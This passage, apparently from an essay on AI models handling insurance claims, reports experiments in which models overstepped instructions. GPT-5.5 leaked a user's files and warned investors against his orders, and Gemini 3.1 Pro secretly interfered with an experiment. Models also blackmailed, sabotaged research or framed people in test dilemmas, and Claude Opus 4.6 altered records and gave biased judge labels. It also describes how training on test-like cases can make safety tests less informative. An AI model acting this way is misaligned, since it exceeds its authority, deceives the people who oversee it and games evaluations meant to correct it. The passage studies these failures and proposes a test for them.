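These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of cost pressure. Rivasseau told every model to protect profits, so there was no comparison group without that pressure. The study of tongue reconstruction described earlier cast GPT-4o as a reviewer with limited resources, but it compared different patients, not different budgets.

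Some models went too far when they had doubts. In one run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sent facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to continue, because a model that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious and irreversible harm. In another scenario, models objected to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Most of the other models that interfered did so without permission but told the team. A claims model that overrode a denial and told the insurer would be easier to correct than one that hid the override, but both would be doing more than reporting a doubt.

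An insurer might also split the work among several models, one to extract facts, another to apply the policy and a third to write the letter. The model writing the letter might then have no way to detect that the reason it gives for the decision is false. An April 2026 study summarised on Anthropic's blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

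None of these experiments gave a model insurance or benefit claims to decide, but a suitable test would not be hard to build. Researchers could run 200 files with known answers under a neutral instruction, then with a note that the insurer has overspent this quarter, and then with orders to give a generic reason or leave out appeal rights. They would count false denials, false approvals, misleading letters and doubts reported to the deployer. Because the files stay the same, any change in these counts would come from the instruction.

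### Whether training can make the duties reliable

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that showing a model many examples of honest denial letters would not be enough to train these duties. It reports tests of older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the model behaved well reduced that only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

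Training on quite different examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice, produced the same improvement as the best training on similar cases, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. This is encouraging for claims work, which will rarely resemble anything in a developer's training data.

Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they used tools. A claims model also uses tools to open files and send letters, so good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave when handling claims.

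Training on cases that resemble a test can make the test less informative. Such training lowered the measured misbehaviour without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. If a developer trained a model on denial letters and then reported a perfect score on similar letters, an insurer would learn little about how the model would handle a new kind of claim or an unusual instruction.

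Kutasov and colleagues used mostly small and mid-sized models, and they don't claim that their tests would reveal every situation where a model might cause harm. Anthropic has used these methods on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, but later models still fail in some settings. In the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 altered company records in 8 of 20 runs and, as a judge, gave the wrong label in 62 percent of calls when the true label would discourage refusals.

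If a model wrote a million denial letters a year and misstated the reason in 1 percent of them, any of those 10,000 people who appealed would prepare to argue against the wrong reason. A deployer can catch many other errors with ordinary software that blocks any letter without appeal rights or a specific reason. Checking whether the stated reason is the real one is harder because someone would have to compare a sample of letters with the case files.
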